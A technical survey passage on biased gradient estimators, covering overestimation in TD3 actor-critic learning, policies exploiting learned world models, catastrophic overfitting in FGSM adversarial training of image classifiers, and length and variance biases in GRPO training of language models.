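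Temporal-difference learning then spreads the error, because an overestimate for one state enters the targets for the states before it. If every update adds 0.1 to the target, the predictions settle 0.1/(1 − γ) too high, which is 10 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. A constant excess wouldn't change the gradient the actor follows, but the errors differ between actions. The actor becomes more likely to choose a poor action whose predicted value is too high, which can make the next predictions worse.

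Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, a standard actor-critic method, on two simulated walking robots. The critic's average prediction over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return of 1,000 episodes. Existing remedies that use one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them helped only partly, because the two networks were too similar. Either one was a slowly updated copy of the other, or both learned from the same stored experience.

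Their own method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower prediction in the target:

$$y=r+\gamma\min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\,Q_2(s',a')\big).$$

It also updates the actor half as often as the critics and adds a little noise to $a'$ so that a narrow false peak in a critic has less influence.

Taking the lower of the two critics' predictions replaces one bias with another. If both predictions are correct on average and have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower one is 0.56 too low on average. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this error because the policy avoids underrated actions, so underestimates don't spread the way overestimates do. However, the agent may neglect a good action that both critics underrate.

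Their ablation study supports both points. The table gives average returns at the end of training, over ten runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Base method plus minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| TD3 without minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |

On Ant, the minimum accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On HalfCheetah, adding it to the base method lowered the return by almost a quarter, and removing it from TD3 made little difference. Overestimation was therefore a serious obstacle on some robots and a minor one on others.

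Later methods try to avoid both errors. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) builds on TD3 and focuses on underestimation. It also describes an earlier variant whose target mixes the minimum of the two critics with their average, so the amount of pessimism can be adjusted. *Mitigating Estimation Errors by Twin TD-Regularized Actor and Critic* (Zhong, Wu and Si, 2023) addresses errors in both directions and reports better performance than TD3 on a standard set of control tasks, though it combines this change with several other improvements.

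### Training in learned simulators

An agent can also learn a model of the whole environment. It fits a dynamics model, which predicts the next state, and often a reward model, then trains its policy on simulated trajectories. Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft this way, inside a video model trained largely on recorded play. A policy trained in such a simulator can find transitions that the model predicts wrongly and get high simulated returns that don't carry over to the real environment (*RENEW*, 2026).

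*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. However, the definition counts any wrongly ranked pair, even if the difference is small and the optimiser is unlikely to encounter the pair. For a relaxed version of the definition, the paper derives a safe horizon, a planning length within which exploitation doesn't occur.

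In *On Training in Imagination* (2026), Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues separate the damage done by the two models. Let $\epsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ be the largest errors of the reward and dynamics models for a single step. The simulated return of a policy then differs from its true return by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_{\text{rew}}+\frac{\gamma\,c\,L_r}{1-\gamma\,c\,L_f}\,\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right),\qquad c=1+L_\pi.$$

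The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ bound how much the next state, the reward and the chosen action change when their inputs change slightly. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L_f=0.5$ and $L_r=L_\pi=1$, the reward error is multiplied by 10 and the dynamics error by 180. The dynamics error has the larger factor because an error in the state carries over into all later steps.

The bound held in all 525 test cases, though at the median it was about 65 times the actual difference. It requires $\gamma\,c\,L_f$ to be below 1, which excludes environments where small differences grow faster than the discount shrinks them. It also limits only the error in the return, not in its gradient.

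Dynamics may also be harder to learn than rewards. In a synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data cut the reward model's squared error by 89% but the dynamics model's by only 22%. Those figures depend on the networks and dimensions they chose.

Simulated trajectories are cheap, so an engineer might hope to overcome a poor reward model by generating more of them. Timor and colleagues prove that this works for random noise but not for bias. Suppose the reward model adds an error $b(s,a)$ to each reward, and let $B(\theta)$ be the expected discounted sum of these errors under the current policy. With $K$ trajectories, the score-function estimate $\tilde g$ satisfies

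$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g]=\nabla J+\nabla B,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\tilde g-\nabla J\|^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}]}{K}+\|\nabla B\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected true return and $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from a single trajectory. Only the first part of the squared error shrinks as $K$ grows.

For example, an agent chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0.8, taking the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ the true gradient is 0.05. If the reward model overrates the second action by 0.3, the gradient estimate averages −0.025. A single trajectory might still give the right sign by luck, but the average over a million almost certainly won't. If the model overrates both actions by 0.3, the gradient is still correct, because the error is the same whichever action the agent takes.

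The proof assumes that the trajectories follow the true dynamics. In a learned simulator, the average converges to the gradient of the simulated return, which includes the dynamics model's errors.

People often have to label the rewards, so the result for noise can help decide how to spend a labelling budget. If the errors average zero and are independent at every step, the extra variance shrinks in proportion to $1/K$, and many cheap labels can be better than a few careful ones. If doubling the price of a label cuts its variance by less than half, the cheapest labels give the least extra variance for a fixed budget. But this applies only to labels that the optimiser uses directly. A reward model fitted to noisy labels makes the same error every time it scores the same state and action, so noise in its training data becomes bias in the policy's gradient.

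An optimiser doesn't always exploit a learned model's errors, even when it searches using the model's gradient. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses this gradient to improve a short sequence of planned actions, carries out the first action, and then plans again. On a task where a jointed pendulum has to swing upright, predicted and actual returns stayed close over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this is because the planning horizon is short and because replanning at every step corrects for the model's errors as they appear. It also cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

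Training a policy for longer against a learned model requires new data from the states the policy now visits. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes World-VLA-Loop, which trains robot policies in a model that predicts video frames and whether the robot succeeds. A fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the updated policy visits, so the method trains the model further on that policy's trajectories.

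## Adversarial training with a one-step attack

Training can destroy a gradient estimator's accuracy. This happens gradually in contrastive divergence, as the weights grow, but it can happen within a single epoch in adversarial training, a method for making image classifiers harder to fool.

### The worst-case loss

Changing an image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Adversarial training tries to prevent this by minimising the worst loss that any such change can cause:

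$$f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\ell$ the loss and $\delta$ the perturbation, or change to the pixels. The radius $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. A common choice is 8/255, which is 8 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. Training on a weaker perturbation therefore gives a biased gradient. Finding the worst perturbation exactly takes too long for a deep network, so training uses an approximate search, called an attack.

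The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss as linear in the pixels. A linear loss is highest at a corner of the allowed region, so FGSM moves every pixel by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

Training with a one-step attack needs one extra gradient per update, which roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, computing a new gradient after each one and clipping the perturbation if it leaves the allowed region. PGD is more accurate, but each added step requires more computation. Researchers also use it for testing, often with 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

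### The collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. At first the cheap attack was nearly as good as the expensive one, and the average PGD loss never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5%. Around epoch 23, this changed abruptly:

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
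|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment measures how close the loss is to linear within the allowed region. It compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\big],$$

where $\eta$ changes each pixel by a random amount of at most $\epsilon$. The value is 1 if the loss is linear, in which case FGSM finds the exact worst case. It is near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated.

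*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on training data and worse on new data. Here the network overfits to the attack, so accuracy under FGSM rises even on test images, while accuracy under PGD collapses even on the training images.

The estimator is accurate at the start of training because a randomly initialised network is close to linear at this scale. Gradient alignment began at 0.85 in ResNet-18. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that the alignment in a very wide one-layer network with random weights is at least 0.5 at any radius, and close to 1 when the radius is small.

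### How curvature hides the worst case

A one-pixel example shows how training can make the estimator fail. Let $\delta$ be the pixel's change in units of the radius, and suppose the loss is

$$3+\theta\,(\delta-2\delta^2),$$

where $\theta$, between 0 and 1, controls the curvature. The slope at $\delta=0$ is positive, so FGSM moves to $\delta=1$ and finds a loss of $3-\theta$. The true worst case is at $\delta=\tfrac14$, where the loss is $3+\theta/8$. Gradient descent on the FGSM loss therefore raises $\theta$, although this makes the worst case worse. At $\theta=0.8$, the FGSM loss is 2.2 and the true worst-case loss is 3.1.

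PGD with steps of 0.2 moves to 0.2 and then alternates between 0.4 and 0.2. The loss at both points increases with $\theta$, so training with PGD would lower $\theta$, as it should.

As with contrastive divergence, a limit on the bias measured early in training may not hold later. The outcome resembles adversarial Goodhart, except that there is no second agent.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found a similar shape in real networks. After the collapse, a new decision boundary crosses the direction of the FGSM step. A short step in that direction fools the network, but the full step overshoots into a region where the network classifies correctly again. When they trained with a different one-step attack, the network collapsed without forming such a boundary. Instead, the attack's perturbations became too short to fool the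 network.

### A single filter

Catastrophic overfitting doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four 3-by-3 filters, using a perturbation radius of 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6. The PGD loss grew about tenfold while the FGSM loss fell, as in the one-pixel example.

One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges and amplifies fine noise. A typical version multiplies the central pixel by 8 and each of its eight neighbours by −1, and adds the results. It outputs 0 on any uniform patch, but changing each pixel by one unit can shift the output by up to 16.

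This sensitivity matters because each filter feeds into ReLU units, which pass on a gradient only when their input is positive (when they are "on"). On a clean image, most of the filter's units were off. Small random noise switched nearly half of them on, so the gradients at the two points came from largely different units. For a single filter whose outputs all have equal weight, gradient alignment is the number of units on at both points, divided by the square root of the product of the number on at the first point and the number on at the second. If 2 units are on for the clean image, 50 for the noisy one and 1 for both, the alignment is $1/\sqrt{2\times50}=0.1$.

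Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters that caused the failure in deep networks.

### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could work if each attack began at a random point in the allowed region. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the final accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44%. Lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46%, but with a step of 16/255 it fell back to 0%. Training with seven-step PGD reached 51% but took more than five times as long.

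They suggested that random starts help because they make the perturbations more varied, since plain FGSM only produces perturbations at the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner during training. Accuracy under PGD attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety wasn't necessary.

Their own explanation is that random starts shorten the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With a step of $\alpha$, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

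$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

For a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, this is about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did almost as well as FGSM with random starts (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping). In the one-pixel example, any step shorter than half the radius gives the gradient for $\theta$ the correct sign.

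Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, however. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped clipping the result. Accuracy under PGD rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the largest radius that worked rose from 8/255 to 11/255, even though perturbations are longer without clipping.

Both remedies have limits. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, random starts raised the largest perturbation at which FGSM training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. Shorter steps train the network against smaller perturbations than it has to withstand, which leaves it less robust than PGD training does.

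The pattern also varies between data sets. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but training with random starts collapsed at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't have the resources to repeat these runs with different random seeds.

### Penalising curvature and stopping early

Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which adds a penalty proportional to one minus the gradient alignment. The penalty discourages the curvature that makes FGSM fail. The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, averaged over five runs.

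| Training method | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.4% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

Two-step PGD collapsed in some runs at the larger radius, so a second step only postpones the problem. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but it differentiates through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. At 16/255, some GradAlign runs still collapsed because its penalty was too weak.

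It takes less compute to detect the collapse and stop training. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one mini-batch of training images, and stopped if accuracy suddenly dropped. For plain FGSM at 8/255, this produced a network with 39% accuracy under PGD. But because training had ended too soon, its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 71%, compared with 85% for a full run with random starts.

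The check also needs a strong enough attack, because a weak one can miss the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked a collapse at small intervals and found that it took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Meanwhile, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, while a ten-step attack showed that the network was losing its robustness.

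### Features that trigger the collapse

Local curvature explains why FGSM stops working, but not why the network becomes curved. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, argue that the cause lies in the data. They added a simple pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and varied its strength. At radii of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images doesn't collapse. With the patterns, the result depended on their strength:

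- If the pattern was much weaker than the radius, the network ignored it and stayed robust.
- If it was much stronger, the network could classify robustly from the pattern alone.
- If the two were similar, training collapsed.

In the third case, the pattern identifies the class perfectly but an attacker can largely erase it, so a robust network must also use the original image. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked which features the network used by testing it on images with the wrong class's pattern. The network used both the image and the pattern before the collapse, but afterwards it relied on the pattern alone, as a network trained without attacks does.

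The researchers propose that the network becomes curved in order to combine the two kinds of feature. The curvature then makes FGSM ineffective, so training no longer pushes the network to be robust, and it goes back to using the easy feature. In support of this, curvature at first rose just as steeply under PGD training, where it gave no advantage against the attack. It then levelled off under PGD but ended 100 times higher under FGSM. When they removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, curvature stayed low and training didn't collapse.

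The two accounts give the same description of how FGSM fails but different causes for the first rise in curvature. In the one-pixel example, the faulty gradient causes this rise, while Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute it to the task. The PGD comparison favours the second explanation for that early phase, but the later explosion under FGSM is consistent with both explanations.

The evidence from unmodified images is less direct. Curvature followed the same two phases on the original CIFAR-10, but it is hard to tell which natural features play the role of the patterns. Removing fine detail from the images raised the accuracy of FGSM-trained models under PGD from 0% to 47% at 8/255, but accuracy stayed at 0% at 16/255.

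More recent papers also describe the collapse as a shortcut. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger makes a model give a particular answer. On this view, the network has learned to treat the attack's pattern as a trigger.

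### Drift in the weights

Pan's November 2026 paper questions whether the network gains anything from the collapse. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of them. During the collapse, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy with the averaged weights stayed at 44–46%. Pan then evaluated the network at points on a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed weights than at the averaged ones, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness along the line.

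Pan concludes that gradient noise makes the weights drift in a direction where the training loss is nearly flat. If so, the weights drift because the loss barely pulls them back, not because the optimiser is exploiting FGSM's error.

The measurements are inconclusive. The path starts at the averaged weights, not at the weights the optimiser had just before the collapse, so the optimiser's own loss may still have fallen. Training also used label smoothing, which spreads part of each target over the wrong classes. With the usual formula, this keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for a perfect classifier, while uniform guessing gives 2.3, so a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of that range. Pan also reports that the drift under plain FGSM has a persistent direction, which noise alone wouldn't produce. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's one-layer network, the FGSM loss did fall.

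### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods with the same networks and training schedule, and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table shows averages over three runs for some of the methods. LIET and NuAT are one-step methods with additional safeguards, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

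| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |

The best one-step methods now nearly match PGD on these data sets in less than half the time. But success on one data set doesn't guarantee success on another, as NuAT shows, and some methods still vary greatly between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took longer than PGD. Pan and Yao kept each run's best checkpoint according to a ten-step PGD test, a form of early stopping that improves these scores.

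*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a one-step attack that adapts its shape to the gradient. It prevented the collapse in every configuration tested at 8/255 and used 1.02 times as much compute as FGSM training.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) address the fixed length of the FGSM step. They found that a collapsed network may resist a step of 6/255 but fail against one of 2/255. Their warning signal, PertAlign, is the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step. Training already computes nearly all of this, so the signal adds almost no computation. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

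SORA then adjusts the step length. If the slope along the attack direction changes from $s_0$ to $s_1$ over a step of length $\alpha$, a quadratic loss peaks at

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-s_1/s_0}.$$

In the one-pixel example, the slope changes from $\theta$ to $-3\theta$ over a step of 1, so the formula gives a step of ¼, which is the true worst case. SORA uses a fixed number in place of $\alpha$, estimates the ratio of slopes from earlier batches, and draws each pixel's step at random up to the resulting length.

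On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always used the longest step allowed. Adjusting the step length mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, where SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and two earlier remedies scored below 2%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the earlier methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard data sets.

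Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs of the underlying one-step method collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and those averaged 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With so few runs, Pan calculates that the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 53%. The resets don't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too. One collapsed run kept a high PGD accuracy on validation images after losing its robustness on test images, and Pan knows of no validation measure that would have revealed the collapse.

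## Averaging and penalty terms in language-model reinforcement learning

Many of the gradient errors described so far come from saving computation. In reinforcement learning for language models, some errors come instead from small choices in how the loss is written, such as what to divide it by or where to put a penalty. Correcting them takes a few lines of code, but the corrected loss doesn't always train a better model.

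### Training on rewarded answers

A developer gives the model a question, often from mathematics or programming, and the model writes several answers by sampling one token at a time. A program checks each answer and returns a reward $R$, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective $J$ is the expected reward, so higher is better here.

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score-function estimator therefore gives

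$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $q$ the question, $o_t$ the token at position $t$, $o_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $b$ a baseline. The difference $R-b$ is the advantage. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a token's weight can leave out any reward earned before that token without changing the average gradient. When the only reward comes at the end, there is nothing to leave out, and every token in an answer has the same advantage.

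Generating answers is slow, so developers often take several steps on one batch. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) allows for this with an importance weight on each token,

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. With $A_t$ for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

$$\sum_t\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

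If $\epsilon=0.2$, the gradient for a token becomes zero once its probability has risen by 20% when the advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% when it is negative. Clipping has no effect on the first step, when every ratio is 1 apart from small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it.

Standard PPO trains a second network to estimate the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, saves that expense by comparing $G$ answers to the same question:

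$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO then maximises the average of

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^G\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

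usually minus a KL penalty. Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. Neither the division by $|o_i|$ nor the division by the standard deviation appears in the exact gradient.

### Dividing by answer length

Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. GRPO penalises it by 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but by only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. The exact gradient would give every token the same weight, whatever the answer's length. GRPO therefore favours longer answers among wrong ones and shorter answers among right ones.

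The bias can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a model chooses among three complete answers with equal probability. Each answer has its own logit, the number that determines its probability. The table shows the average update to each logit, with the mean reward as the baseline. It leaves out the standard deviation, which would only rescale each column.

| Answer | Exact gradient | Divided by length, times 1,000 |
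|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.22 | +0.56 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.11 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.11 | +0.22 |

The model becomes more likely to give the long wrong answer. With the baseline held fixed, the second column is the exact gradient of a different objective, the expected value of the advantage divided by the answer's length.

Liu, Chen and colleagues described this bias in March 2025 in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They also examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, all of which divided by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training text fills a context of the same length and the division only rescales the loss.

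Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions and divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length. In the remaining advantage, $R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)$, the mean still includes the answer's own reward. This multiplies the average gradient by $(G-1)/G$, a reduction that a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO substantially shortened wrong answers while preserving accuracy.

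### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. With one right answer in eight, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantages. With four in eight, it is 0.5, so the division only doubles them. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because very easy and very hard questions gain weight.

Those questions still have less weight in the update than questions of medium difficulty. The absolute advantages of all eight answers add up to 1.75 for the question with one right answer and 4 for the question with four. Dividing by the standard deviation raises these totals to 5.3 and 8.

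If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward in a large group is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing the gradient of $p$ by this gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so the optimiser in effect maximises that function instead of $p$. The function rises with $p$, so for a single question the optimiser still moves towards the right answer. The bias matters when improving on one question makes the model worse at another, because raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 counts about three times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

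Noise can make this weighting more harmful. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves that the division raises a lower limit on the gradient's variance in inverse proportion to the variance of the reward. Other things being equal, the limit is about 25 times as high for a question with a 1% success rate as for one with a 50% success rate. The division scales a question's signal and noise equally, so it does no harm to a question on its own. In a mixed batch, however, the noise from questions with very high or very low success rates can obscure the signal from the others.

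Many questions contribute nothing to the policy gradient because the answers in their group are all right or all wrong, which makes every advantage zero. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each question in two common training sets. Only 46.9% of the questions in one set and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong answers.

### Why answers grow longer

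DeepSeek presented the growing length of R1-Zero's answers as a sign of developing reasoning skills. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias contributed to this growth. Their training runs are stronger evidence for this than a comparison of the lengths of right and wrong answers. In their analysis of R1-Zero, wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and right ones 4,965, but the ratio of about 1.7 was the same in the base model before reinforcement learning. They suggest that hard questions lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

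In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the growth in answer length to giving every token in an answer the same advantage, combined with dividing by length. But only the division by length biases the gradient. When the only reward comes at the end, the exact gradient requires equal advantages. They do make the gradient noisy, because useful and useless tokens get the same credit.

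The importance of the bias may also depend on the rest of the algorithm. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that it has little effect in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update and push length in opposite directions. They compared GRPO with GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of single tokens, on a model that handles images and text. With all other settings the same, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They argue that GSPO's clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones, which leaves mainly the pressure towards short right answers.

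Multiplying each answer's loss by its length stopped answers from shrinking and raised accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, by up to 6.9 percentage points over GSPO. The training data also affected length, since under GSPO answers shrank on one data set but grew when the researchers added harder mathematics questions. The balance between right and wrong answers also doesn't refute the claim about wrong answers, since the average length can stay the same while wrong answers get longer and right ones get shorter.

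Removing the division by each answer's length doesn't guarantee short answers. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers. Without a length penalty, answers to AIME 2024 questions averaged more than 12,000 tokens and 19.5% were right. With the best penalty, they averaged about 6,600 tokens and 24.7% were right.

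As answers got longer, they varied more, but the model's most frequent answer was right on more questions, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped improving or fallen. A rise in length without a rise in single-answer accuracy can therefore have causes other than a biased loss. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, nonetheless recommends Dr. GRPO for this symptom.

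The weight the loss gives to wrong answers matters because much of the learning comes from them. Mu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 35.0% when it trained on only the wrong answers, 34.0% on only the right answers and 36.4% on both. They report that these findings hold despite the length bias.

### The variance cost of the correction

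He, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *VL Norm* that removing the division by length makes the gradient noisier. An answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so if the tokens' errors are roughly independent, the gradient's variance grows in proportion to the answer's length. The researchers confirmed this pattern with 128 answers to one mathematics question.

Let $L_i$ be the length of answer $i$. If the average gradient is the same at every length, the noise relative to the signal is proportional to

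$$\text{GRPO: }\frac1{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/L_i}},\qquad\text{Dr. GRPO: }\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i L_i}}{G}.$$

For one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, these are 9.5 and 16.6, so Dr. GRPO has 1.7 times as much relative noise. The two values are equal only when all answers have the same length.

He and colleagues propose weights proportional to $1/L_i$ that always add up to the same total. They tested this method, VL Norm, on MATH-style problems and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight answers per question, at each run's best checkpoint. The first three rows and the last use the same advantage formula, while "full Dr. GRPO" also removes the standard deviation from it.

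| Method | CountDown, 3B model | CountDown, 7B model | Mathematics, 3B model | Mathematics, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO averaging | 81.1% | 82.7% | 50.9% | 57.3% |
| DAPO averaging | 80.0% | 80.4% | 50.5% | 57.8% |
| Dr. GRPO averaging | 78.1% | 79.0% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Full Dr. GRPO | 75.5% | 80.9% | 50.6% | 57.9% |
| VL Norm | 84.7% | 82.1% | 50.6% | 59.0% |

GRPO's biased averaging outperformed Dr. GRPO on CountDown, where many answers ran past the length limit and added noise. The methods performed nearly equally on mathematics. The bias that Liu and colleagues identified is real, but in some settings removing it adds noise that reduces accuracy more than the bias does.

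He and colleagues call VL Norm unbiased, but their proof treats the lengths as fixed and assumes that the average gradient doesn't depend on them. The policy determines the lengths, and they differ between right and wrong answers. Within a group, VL Norm also gives answers the same relative weights as GRPO does, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens still gets a tenth of the penalty per token. VL Norm changes only the weight of the whole group, which is larger for questions with longer answers. Its advantage over GRPO therefore can't come from removing the length bias.

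*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) describes an imbalance in both kinds of averaging. If half the answers to a question are right, and the wrong ones are twice as long, equal weight per token gives the wrong answers twice as much total weight. Averaging within each answer avoids this, but then a short answer counts as much as a long one. However, the exact gradient also gives every token in a group equal weight, so the first imbalance may cause instability but is not a bias.

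### Two ways to estimate the KL penalty

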